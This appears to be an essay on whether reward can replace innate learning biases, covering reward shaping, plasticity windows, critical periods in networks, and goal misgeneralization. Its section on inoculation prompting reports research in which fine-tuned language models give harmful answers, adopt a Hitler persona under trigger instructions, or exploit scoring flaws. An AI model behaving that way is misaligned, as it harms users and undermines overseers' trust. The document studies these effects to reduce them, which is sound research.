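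Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gave 100. Whenever the learner entered a square, the square got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the square's distance from the goal, which on average rewarded the learner for moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both versions slowed learning, but the learners still found the shortest route.

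A changing potential is not equivalent to any set of starting values, because starting values are set before the changes happen. Suppose a young monkey has often visited a neighbouring troop and gained nothing, so all its estimates are 0. At puberty, the potential of being with that troop rises to 1, while home and the end of the visit keep a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, setting out now earns 0.9 and ending the visit earns −1. Over the next five visits, the monkey's estimate for setting out is 0.45, 0.45, 0.34, 0.23 and 0.14, and it then keeps falling towards 0. The monkey's interest in its neighbours therefore surges at puberty and then fades. A high starting value could not produce this, because it would have worn off during the childhood visits.

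The equivalence holds again if the learner keeps separate estimates for each age, because a potential that depends on state and age is then a fixed potential over a larger set of states. But such a learner can never reuse what it has learned.

Changing potentials can have lasting effects when several learners interact. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which one learner chooses between a safe outcome worth 5 to each player and a risky branch worth 10 to each if both then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. With several learners, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no learner gains by changing its own policy alone. Without shaping, pairs learned to get the 10 less than 10% of the time. With randomly changing potentials they did so more often, because the extra rewards changed what they tried early on. In a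 group of social animals, a temporary reward in youth might therefore influence which of several stable habits the group adopts.

### A potential made from the learner's own estimates

Genes set their rules before birth, so an innate schedule of potentials is a fixed function of age. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from a rule whose parameters change during learning. If the potential depends only on time, Devlin and Kudenko's theorem holds once time is added to the state. If the potential depends on the learner's estimates, the theorem covers only a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, and does not by itself guarantee the same best policy in the original environment.

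*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a separate proof for one such reward. The potential is the learner's current estimate of a state's value, V(s), multiplied by a constant η. For a learner that keeps one value per state, the prediction error is then

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

which we can rearrange as

(1 + η) [ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The extra reward therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the original reward by 1 + η. If we also multiply the original reward by 1 + η, only the learning rate changes. An η of 1 doubles it, and an η of −0.5 halves it. If η varies with age, a learner-dependent reward can have the same effect as any rise or fall in the learning rate, as long as the rate changes equally for everything the animal learns.

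The proof shows that a Q-learner's estimates converge without changing the ranking of actions if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ at 0.99, as in the tests on Atari video games, the upper limit is about 0.005. Yet the best overall value of η across 40 games was about 2, which the theory doesn't explain. With the best of six values for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. Choosing the best value after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. Part of the gain may also come from an effectively higher learning rate, although the equivalence is not exact for the deep networks tested.

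### Closing a window

The proven range stops just short of η = −1, where learning stops altogether. At that value, with the original reward multiplied by 1 + η and so removed, the error is always zero. The corresponding reward for a Q-learner is

r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, b)

This reward always equals what the learner predicted, so the learner's estimates never change. A baseline learner given this reward will therefore behave as if its plasticity window had closed, even though it could otherwise learn for life.

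Suppose a chick has adopted a person as its parent. Its Q-value for following the person is 0.7, the best Q-value in the next state is 0.5, and γ is 0.9. To close the window, the reward must be 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.25 whatever happens, so that the chick experiences every outcome as exactly what it expected. If following leads to food worth 1, the reward system has to subtract 0.75. If it leads to an injury worth −1, the system has to add 1.25.

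The match is very close. If every change in the learner's weights is proportional to the prediction error, an error of zero leaves all the weights unchanged. The baseline learner then also responds to unfamiliar situations as the original would.

The reward depends on the learner, but the reward system needs only one copy of the learner's estimates, made when the window closes, because they don't change after that. Genes could not supply this copy in advance unless they could predict what the chick would learn, since a chick that adopts a hen needs a different reward from one that adopts a person.

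If a plasticity window closes for colour but not for smell, a single reward value cannot reproduce the effect, because reducing the prediction error to zero would stop learning about both. Likewise, a single reward value cannot reproduce different associabilities for two cues that occur together.

### Why reward cannot reopen a window

When the learning rate is zero, the update multiplies the prediction error by zero, so no reward, however large, can change the estimate, even one that depends on the learner.

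Whether reward can replace a plasticity window therefore depends on the baseline. So far, the baseline learner has kept the same learning rate for life, so reward only has to reproduce the effect of the window closing. If the baseline learner instead had an adult's lack of plasticity from birth, no reward could reproduce what the original learner acquired in its youth.

A low learning rate still allows some learning, but in practice it may be almost as limiting as a rate of zero. Suppose a monkey's rate for one part of its learning has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. If its estimate starts at 0, a fruit worth 1 would once have raised the estimate to 0.1. The same change now requires a reward of 100. Any part of the brain that still learned at the old rate would also receive that reward, and its estimate would rise to 10.

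A learner can also lose plasticity without any change in its learning rate. Many artificial networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative. Suppose one such unit multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 0.5, and its output is the learner's estimate. A punishment of −10 that ends the episode gives an error of −10.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls to −0.55. The unit now outputs zero for every positive input, and the standard update no longer changes the weight because small changes in the weight don't affect the output. If the unit's inputs are always positive, no later reward can restore the plasticity it lost after this one extreme punishment.

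*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* examines whether standard deep networks suffer a lasting decline in their ability to learn. Because one short run might not reveal such a decline, it tests many networks, learning algorithms and settings over long periods, partly on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures. This takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, so a similar study of large language models was not feasible at the time. If a network can no longer turn errors into useful changes after long training, larger errors will not necessarily help.

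### A window for social learning in mice

Young mice readily learn to prefer a place they associate with company, but adult mice mostly do not. According to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, a review that summarises the original 2019 experiments, this learning peaks in adolescence. MDMA restored it in adults when they received the drug in company, but not when they were isolated.

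Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, tested whether other drugs do the same. They gave adult mice a single dose at 96 days of age and tested them two days later for a preference for bedding associated with company. The 15 mice that received psilocybin developed a preference, and the 17 that received only saline did not. LSD, ketamine and ibogaine also restored the learning. The effect outlasted the drugs by days or weeks:

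| Drug | Latest reported test with a preference | Next reported test without one | Duration of immediate effects in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 2 days | 1 week | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Psilocybin | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| MDMA | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| LSD | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 to 10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 4 weeks | – | 36 to 72 hours |

Nardou and colleagues classified each group as open or closed by comparing it with a curve of normal development fitted to their earlier data. Age accounted for only 11% of the variation in those data, so mice of the same age differ a great deal.

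These results could reflect either a plasticity window or a reward that changes with age. If company is worth 1 to an adolescent mouse and 0 to an adult, the adult will learn no preference for the bedding even if its learning rate has not changed. The drugs might simply make company pleasant again.

Measurements in brain tissue favour a change in plasticity. Nardou and colleagues applied oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, to slices of the nucleus accumbens from adult mice. Oxytocin weakened the incoming connections in tissue from mice that had received a psychedelic, but not in tissue from mice given saline or cocaine. The researchers had previously linked this form of plasticity to social reward learning. The psychedelics had no detectable effect on the connections before oxytocin was added, which suggests that they restored the capacity to change without causing the change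 themselves. Each group had only four to eight cells. If oxytocin is part of what makes company rewarding, a change in the response to it could also be a change in reward.

The window seems to be specific to social learning, since the psychedelics did not affect how much the mice learned from cocaine. Cocaine is strongly rewarding but did not reopen the window, which fits the argument that reward alone cannot restore plasticity. This is a weak test, though, because the mice received cocaine before the social learning and not as a reward for spending time with other mice.

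A better test would use a preference the mouse already has. Suppose a mouse learns in adolescence to prefer a certain bedding, and as an adult it continues to meet companions there. The preference should fade if company has stopped being rewarding, because each meeting would be less rewarding than the mouse expects. It should last if the mouse can no longer learn from company.

### When reward can change the order of experience

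Genes can influence the order in which an animal experiences things, for instance by affecting the age at which its eyes open. Rewards can do this too, but only if the animal's actions affect what comes next. An infant that found nearby objects more rewarding in its first months and distant ones later would tend to study them in that order. But an infant with cataracts sees a blurred image wherever it looks, so no reward can give it sharp images sooner.

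If a learner stores its estimates in a table, the effects of a bad start fade with further experience, as do the effects of innate starting values, but deep networks can retain the effects of early experience for much longer.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs that were blurred at first, as if by a cataract. They made the blur by shrinking each 32-by-32-pixel image to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After removing the blur, they trained every network for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole set), so all the networks saw the same number of sharp images. Networks ended up making many more errors, up to three times as many, if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs. When the blur was applied for only 40 epochs at different stages, it did the most harm if it began around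 epoch 30 and little or none if it began late.

The main experiment varied when networks saw sharp images, but the learning rate also declined during training, so networks that saw them late learned from them more slowly. Achille and colleagues still found a similar critical period with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar check for networks with two inputs, one of them blurred. The order of experience can therefore matter even if the learning rate never changes.

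Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or with scrambled labels. Blur probably does more lasting damage because it teaches the network that images contain no fine detail. The strongest connections formed in the middle layers when the images were sharp, but near the output when they were blurred. Networks that were switched to sharp images early enough reorganised, while those switched later mostly kept the arrangement they had.

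Replacing the early images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about objects. Achille and colleagues compare this with animals reared in darkness, whose critical period can last longer than usual. In both cases, learning the wrong thing seems to do more harm than learning nothing for a while.

This suggests that a reward could keep an animal with blurred vision from learning from the bad images. While the blur lasted, a reward equal to the animal's own prediction would keep the error at zero. Achille and colleagues' networks learned from correct labels rather than reward, so the equivalent would be to give the network its own output as the correct answer. With a constant learning rate, the network would then start on the sharp images in the same condition as a new one. The reward would postpone learning but would not make sharp images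 arrive earlier, so an animal whose learning rate fell with age would use up part of its plasticity window while it waited.

### Competition between two eyes

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Two separate pathways, like two eyes, contributed to the output and learned from the same error at a constant learning rate.

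In one experiment, a network with four layers in each pathway had one pathway temporarily blocked during training. When the block lasted from the start until epoch 150, the other pathway learned everything, and the blocked one never caught up. A block in the middle of training affected only what the network had not yet learned. A block from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect.

A small calculation shows why depth matters. Suppose two pathways have to produce a total output of 1, and each contributes 0.01 at first. We block pathway B just long enough for A's contribution to triple to 0.03, then let both learn in small steps until the error is gone. If all the weights within a pathway are equal, the final contributions are:

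| Layers in each pathway | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

With one layer, both pathways grow at the same rate after the block, so A keeps only its lead of 0.02. With more layers, each weight changes in proportion to the other weights in its pathway, so the stronger pathway grows faster. With two layers, A stays three times as strong as B, and with three layers that ratio increases. Once both have learned, the error is zero, so B stops learning.

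The total is 1 in every row, so all of these networks behave correctly when both pathways work. They behave differently only if A later fails. A block early in life can therefore leave an animal's behaviour in its normal surroundings unchanged but alter how it would cope with losing an eye.

No reward could produce this imbalance in a baseline learner whose pathways start out equal and receive the same input. The pathways would stay equal, like the baseline monkey's strengths for colour and smell. Reward could help prevent the imbalance, though, if it kept the error at zero during the block, because then neither pathway would get ahead. Kleinman and colleagues describe experiments that fit this reasoning, in which covering one eye early in life affected kittens more than covering both.

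They also reproduced a finding about damage to the good eye. They blocked pathway B for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from pathway A. Once the block ended, B learned only that feature, because only that feature still produced an error. In the corresponding animal experiment, animals learned to use a covered eye for the limited information that a damaged part of the other eye could no longer provide.

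It is unclear how much this kind of competition explains critical periods in general. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes it from the gradual loss of learning ability in a whole network, because the competition depends on a deliberate defect in one half of the network that the other half makes up for. An animal with two healthy eyes might have little of this competition and still become less plastic with age.

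Early experience can also have lasting effects without any defect. In a second set of simulations, Kleinman and colleagues trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. Training on one table first made the networks worse at a later one when what they had learned fitted the later table's known entries well enough but gave poor guesses for its missing ones. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

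A brief reward could therefore permanently affect a deep learner by changing what it sees while its early layers are forming. If looking at faces were rewarding only in an infant's first two months, the infant might keep the visual features it learned from faces long after the reward had gone. In a learner that stores its estimates in a table, continued experience would eventually erase the effect. To find out which happens in infants, researchers would have to test how well the infants perceive faces later, since their interest in faces could disappear either way.

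## Architecture, missing distinctions and generalization

No reward can teach a colour-blind monkey to pick only red fruit if red and green fruit are otherwise alike. A brain's architecture determines which situations it can tell apart, and so limits what it can learn from reward. Architecture also influences what an animal does in new situations, where its past rewards may not favour one behaviour over another.

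### What a learner cannot tell apart

Suppose red fruit is nourishing and gives a reward of 1, while green fruit causes illness and gives −1. The original forager can see colour and the baseline forager can't. In the baseline forager, both kinds of fruit produce the same internal state, z. Its estimates and choices depend only on z, so at any moment it is as likely to eat a green fruit as a red one. Learning can change how likely it is to eat in state z, but the change applies equally to both kinds of fruit.

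If 70% of the fruit is red, the baseline forager's estimate for eating stays close to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it eats everything. The original forager eats only the red fruit and earns an average of 0.7 per fruit it finds. Increasing the punishment for green fruit to −3 lowers the baseline forager's estimate to about −0.2, so it eats nothing. Changing the reward can make it eat all the fruit, none of it, or the same fraction of each colour. Under the original reward, the best policy is still to eat only the red fruit, but the baseline forager cannot carry it out.

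The limit holds even if the reward depends on the forager's age or its current estimates. It also holds if the circuit that delivers the reward can detect colour, unless the forager can use the reward itself as a clue. Suppose an innate circuit gives the forager a small pleasure at the sight of red fruit, and the forager remembers that pleasure while it decides whether to eat. Red and green fruit then lead to different internal states, so the forager can learn to eat only after feeling the pleasure. A small discomfort would work just as well, because the signal helps by carrying information about colour, in effect giving the forager another sense.

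In the earlier corridor example, a shaping reward did help a learner that could not tell two states apart, but only because going forward was the right choice in both.

Designers of programs that learn to play Atari video games have often removed colour from the images. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual preparation. The program shrinks each screen from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84, converts it to grey and combines four successive screens. It then can't distinguish two objects that differ only in colour if they turn into the same grey. Combining screens adds a distinction, because four successive pictures of a ball reveal which way it is moving, which a single picture doesn't show.

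A learner can also lack distinctions in its actions. Many of these programs repeat each chosen action for a fixed number of screens, so no reward could teach them to press a button for just one screen.

Hessel and colleagues replaced this preparation with a network that received full-colour screens at full size and had a memory. They also let the program learn how long to repeat an action and adapt how it treated rewards. Results on 57 games stayed competitive, with some better and some worse. Because several things changed at once, the overall results don't show how much colour matters in these games.

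### Teaching a learner to ignore colour

Now suppose the original forager is colour-blind, and the baseline forager sees colour and keeps a separate estimate for each colour. A reward of 0.4 for every fruit brings both of the baseline forager's estimates to 0.4, so it treats red and green fruit alike, as the original does.

The two still learn differently. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 0.4 for one red fruit raises the original's estimate for all fruit from 0 to 0.04, while the baseline forager's estimate for green fruit stays at 0. If a purple fruit appears years later, the original immediately expects 0.4. The baseline forager expects 0, because it has learned to treat red and green alike but hasn't learned to ignore colour.

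The experience required depends on how the baseline forager combines features. Suppose fruit can vary in several irrelevant yes-or-no ways, such as having a spot or an attached leaf. To ensure that the forager ignores them all, its experience has to fix every weight or estimate through which they could affect its behaviour. It therefore has to meet at least this many different kinds of fruit:

| Irrelevant features | One weight per feature | One weight per feature and per pair | Separate estimate for every combination |
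|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

(The two middle columns include one weight for fruit in general.)

These figures are minimums. If every combination is equally common and the fruits arrive in random order, a forager with separate estimates and ten irrelevant features needs about 7,700 fruits to meet each kind at least once. With 20 features it needs about 15 million, which would take over 400 years at 100 fruits a day.

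A forager with one weight per feature needs far less experience because its architecture makes a spot change its estimate of every fruit's value by the same amount. If spots are bad only on fruit with leaves, no reward will let it learn that.

### When two cues always coincide

Suppose every ripe fruit a monkey finds is both red and sweet-smelling, and every unripe one is neither. One reward function gives 1 for eating red fruit, and another gives 1 for eating sweet-smelling fruit. As long as the cues coincide, both functions give the same reward at every step. Two identical monkeys, one with each reward function, would make the same updates if random events went the same way for both. They would end up with identical brains, and so respond the same way to a red fruit with no smell.

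The reward therefore cannot determine which cue the monkeys follow once the cues separate. That depends on everything else about them, including their starting connections, associabilities and architecture. The earlier argument about the span of a learner's experience applied only to weighted sums, but this one applies to every kind of learner.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in deep networks. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for. In the main experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin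 at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

An agent can pick up a coin by accident if the coin lies on its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a separate experiment in which an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, while a baseline agent that was not pursuing the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is weak evidence that the coin itself attracted the agent.

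Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape. An agent with no colour input, tested on objects of equal brightness, could not have followed colour. The same architecture that left the forager unable to choose between fruits would have determined which of two goals this agent pursued.

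Even two parts of one agent can generalize differently from the same rewards. In the CoinRun agent, an actor chose actions and a critic estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. They attribute this difference to different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to generalize one way rather than another. But the actor and critic also learn from different calculations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their structure.

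This can happen even when the cues don't coincide perfectly. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In training, collecting a key had been more frequent than receiving a reward and had predicted reward fairly well.

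### How often the cues have to separate

Separating the cues in a small share of training levels can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, where the goal was cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese's position varied over quite a large region during training.

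*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the cues may not be enough. It considers training that gets an agent close to the best average score, but not necessarily all the way. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cues separate in 1% of levels, an agent that fails only in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that may stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score can therefore produce an agent that follows the wrong cue, and that agent will do badly in environments where the cues usually separate.

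Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in that level. If an agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice in them. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is within some small amount of the minimum will score within that amount of the best in any mixture of the available levels.

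They tested this in three grid mazes. With a fixed mixture of levels, the cues had to separate in about 10% of levels both when the cheese was usually in a corner and in a task with keys and chests. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Every method based on regret worked at 1% in the corner maze, and some worked at lower shares. The most robust method edited levels during training and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked well in all three tasks even when the cues separated in only one level in 100,000. But when it estimated regret instead, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests.

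These remedies change how often the agent encounters levels in which the reward for reaching the cheese or opening a chest is informative, but they don't change the reward itself. They assume that such levels exist and that the reward in them is correct.

### Same feedback, different network

Giving different networks the same feedback directly tests the influence of architecture. The following experiments used correct labels instead of rewards, but labels can be just as ambiguous when two cues coincide.

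Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied artificial tasks with two features, where one predicted the answer better and the other was more available, meaning easier for a network to pick up. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce such a bias.

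Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of an object, and either part was enough to give the right answer. A network with a standard activation function relied on the digits. When only the photograph was informative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Teney and colleagues then used an automatic search to find one activation function that shifted the network towards the digits and another that shifted it towards the photographs.

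The networks trained only on images in which the two parts agreed, but the search scored each activation function on images in which they disagreed, so it used information that the networks lacked. Evolution could work similarly. If a few monkeys in each generation die from eating red fruit with no smell, natural selection can favour brains that rely on smell, even though most monkeys never encounter such fruit.

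The activation function had only a limited influence. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features. In an appendix, Teney and colleagues say that enough further training can erase the effects of starting weights, while those of activation functions remain. This is plausible, because training overwrites weights but doesn't change a fixed activation function. But they did not test it directly, and the return to simple features suggests that an activation function can have a lasting influence without determining which features the network ends up using.

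Wiring can also produce useful behaviour without any training of the weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for networks that perform well when every connection has the same weight, whatever its value. They found small networks that could perform several control tasks, and others that recognised handwritten digits far better than chance. These abilities are in effect innate, so a baseline network with ordinary wiring and random weights could match them only after training. The search still selected networks by their performance on the tasks, so feedback had shaped the wiring in earlier generations.

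### Changing the context of the same behaviour

How a learner generalizes a behaviour also depends on the context in which it learned that behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 on a small set of maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and capitals.

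A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every example replied in English when tested without it, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish without capitals. The training answers were the same in each case. The Spanish instruction did make GPT-4.1 less likely to learn the capitals, but this side effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

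The method also worked on emergent misalignment, a more worrying kind of generalization in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. When tested without this instruction, the models gave far fewer harmful answers but still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similar one with no mention of errors did not.

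Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. This resembles blocking, with the instruction in place of the cue that already predicts the outcome. In a further test, they taught a model an invented association between two names and the use of capitals or Spanish. Instructions that relied on the association worked only after the model had learned it, so what the model already knew affected what it generalized.

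These experiments used fixed answers and no reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, also studies training on fixed answers and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. There is some evidence from reinforcement learning too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that such instructions substantially reduced emergent misalignment in their reinforcement learning. There, the instruction can permit the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, so that it does not learn to associate a rewarded exploit with bad intentions.

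However, the unwanted behaviour may remain tied to the training context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. The model later gave harmful answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. A model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given a formatting instruction from the training data. Models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost never called themselves Hitler by default, but did so nearly every time they received that instruction again. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different training instruction confined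 the behaviour much more narrowly, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has produced itself, which may reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own examples of obviously false answers, it gave harmful answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the original training instruction, compared with 21.6% when the examples came from another model. There were no harmful answers under related or opposite instructions. The advantage of using a model's own examples did not appear in every model tested.

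The instruction is part of the model's experience, not part of its reward. Penalizing Spanish could also have produced English in capitals, provided the model sometimes tried English, but it would have changed the model's behaviour during training. With the instruction, the model keeps using Spanish during training and stops only when the instruction is removed. To get both results from reward alone, training would have to include situations with and without some distinguishing cue, and reward Spanish differently in each.

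### When varied experience removes the ambiguity

Someone who thinks architecture reduces to reward can object that the CoinRun agent had too little experience to learn what its reward was for. With coins in enough different places, the same reward leads to the right behaviour. The experiments support this if the agent can perceive the coin and if the cues appear separately often enough.

If the cues rarely separate, larger rewards can partly compensate. Suppose they separate in 1% of levels, and the reward in those levels is 20 times as large. Failing in all of them then lowers the average reward by up to 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the best behaviour within each level is unchanged. But the reward circuit has to detect those levels, and the learner still gets few chances to practise in them.

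Genes can't ensure that a monkey encounters red fruit with no smell, but they might make touching red leaves or stones rewarding. If the monkey generalized from stones to fruit, it would learn to value redness separately from smell. It would also waste time on stones, at least until the reward stopped. Alternatively, an innate reward for novelty could lead the monkey to seek out odd fruits and so separate the cues on its own. This would help only if such fruits existed and trying them was not too dangerous.

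Reward is not always needed to separate the cues either. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward information there. It learned to go back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. The original reward had left the goal ambiguous, and the agent used a special algorithm to learn from the new levels, so the improvement came from the learner and its experience.

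No learner meets every situation in training, however varied its experience. Adding an unfamiliar situation can remove the ambiguity about how to act in it and make two learners behave alike there, but someone, or natural selection, has to include that situation. To match the original in the situations that remain unfamiliar, the baseline learner would have to generalize in the same way, and reward alone cannot guarantee that.

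## How far a well-chosen reward makes up for a limited learner

No reward can teach a monkey to tell apart things that its brain doesn't distinguish. But a reward may still help the monkey live well, for example by keeping it away from places where it would need to tell them apart. To judge how much a reward helps, we have to compare learners by a score, such as the food they eat in a lifetime. Two learners can earn the same score with quite different behavior, so we can't judge by whether they have the same policy or make the same updates.

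### Choosing a reward by its results

In the optimal reward problem, Singh and colleagues look for the reward function that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness. In symbols, the optimal reward for agent A is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is A's lifetime when it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over many lifetimes in the environments A might be placed in. "Arg max" means the r with the highest average fitness.

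The simplest way to reward an agent for fitness is to reward fitness itself, such as 1 for each child. If this reward is among those compared, the optimal reward can never do worse. It can do better only if the agent is limited, since an agent with enough time, memory and computing power would already maximise fitness when rewarded for it. Real animals are much more limited than that, and a monkey that dies of a snake bite, for example, learns nothing from the loss of fitness.

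### Hunger, thirst and closed boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid, which walls divided into four connected rooms. Throughout each life, one corner had food and another had water, but these corners varied between lives. Eating stopped the animal's hunger for one step. Drinking stopped its thirst, which then had a 10% chance of returning at each step, and the animal could not eat while thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking did not directly increase fitness.

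The animal learned by Q-learning from starting estimates close to zero. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. They judged each one by its average fitness over many lives, with the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best. The best reward function was:

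| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry nearly all the time, so the most important effect of thirst was the difference of 0.04 in the top row. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal ate too rarely.

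The penalty for thirst probably helps because Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. The animal's first meal changes only its estimate for eating. If the water is ten steps from the food, the animal needs more than ten further trips before its estimate for drinking rises at all. With the penalty, drinking brings a benefit straight away. Given unlimited time, the animal would learn to drink without the penalty.

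The small punishment for hunger also helped. When a hungry animal received 0 instead, it did very poorly even with the best reward for eating. Singh and colleagues suspect that this animal explored too little, which fits the earlier result that a constant punishment has the same effect as optimistic starting values.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes it in more detail. The animal had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey inside escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's 20,000-step life. After that, a closed box always contained food.

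The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was penalized less than doing anything else. The animal spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, while an animal with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn this.

Inborn starting values would be a poor substitute here. They would help only if their effect lasted until the food arrived, but it would fade as the animal opened one empty box after another, as Singh and colleagues point out about the equivalent shaping rewards.

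### A reward that reverses the goal

The best reward may even favour the less valuable of two outcomes. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gave a Q-learner a choice between worms, worth 0.04 each, and fish, worth 1. Worms were easy to get, since the agent could stand in one corner and eat. To catch a fish, it had to carry a worm to another corner without eating it on the way. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths:

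| Length of life | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 steps or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

In the middle row, the agent could learn to fish but would not live long enough to make up for the time spent learning. The best reward therefore makes fish unpleasant, although a fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm. In longer lives, worms have to be unpleasant so that the agent doesn't eat its bait. With a reward that kept the true difference in value between fish and worms, fishing became worthwhile only in lives of about 40,000 steps.

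The switch also depended on how often the agent acted at random. An agent that acted randomly more often was more likely to eat the bait by accident, so it needed a longer life before fishing was worthwhile. So the best reward can differ between learners in the same world.

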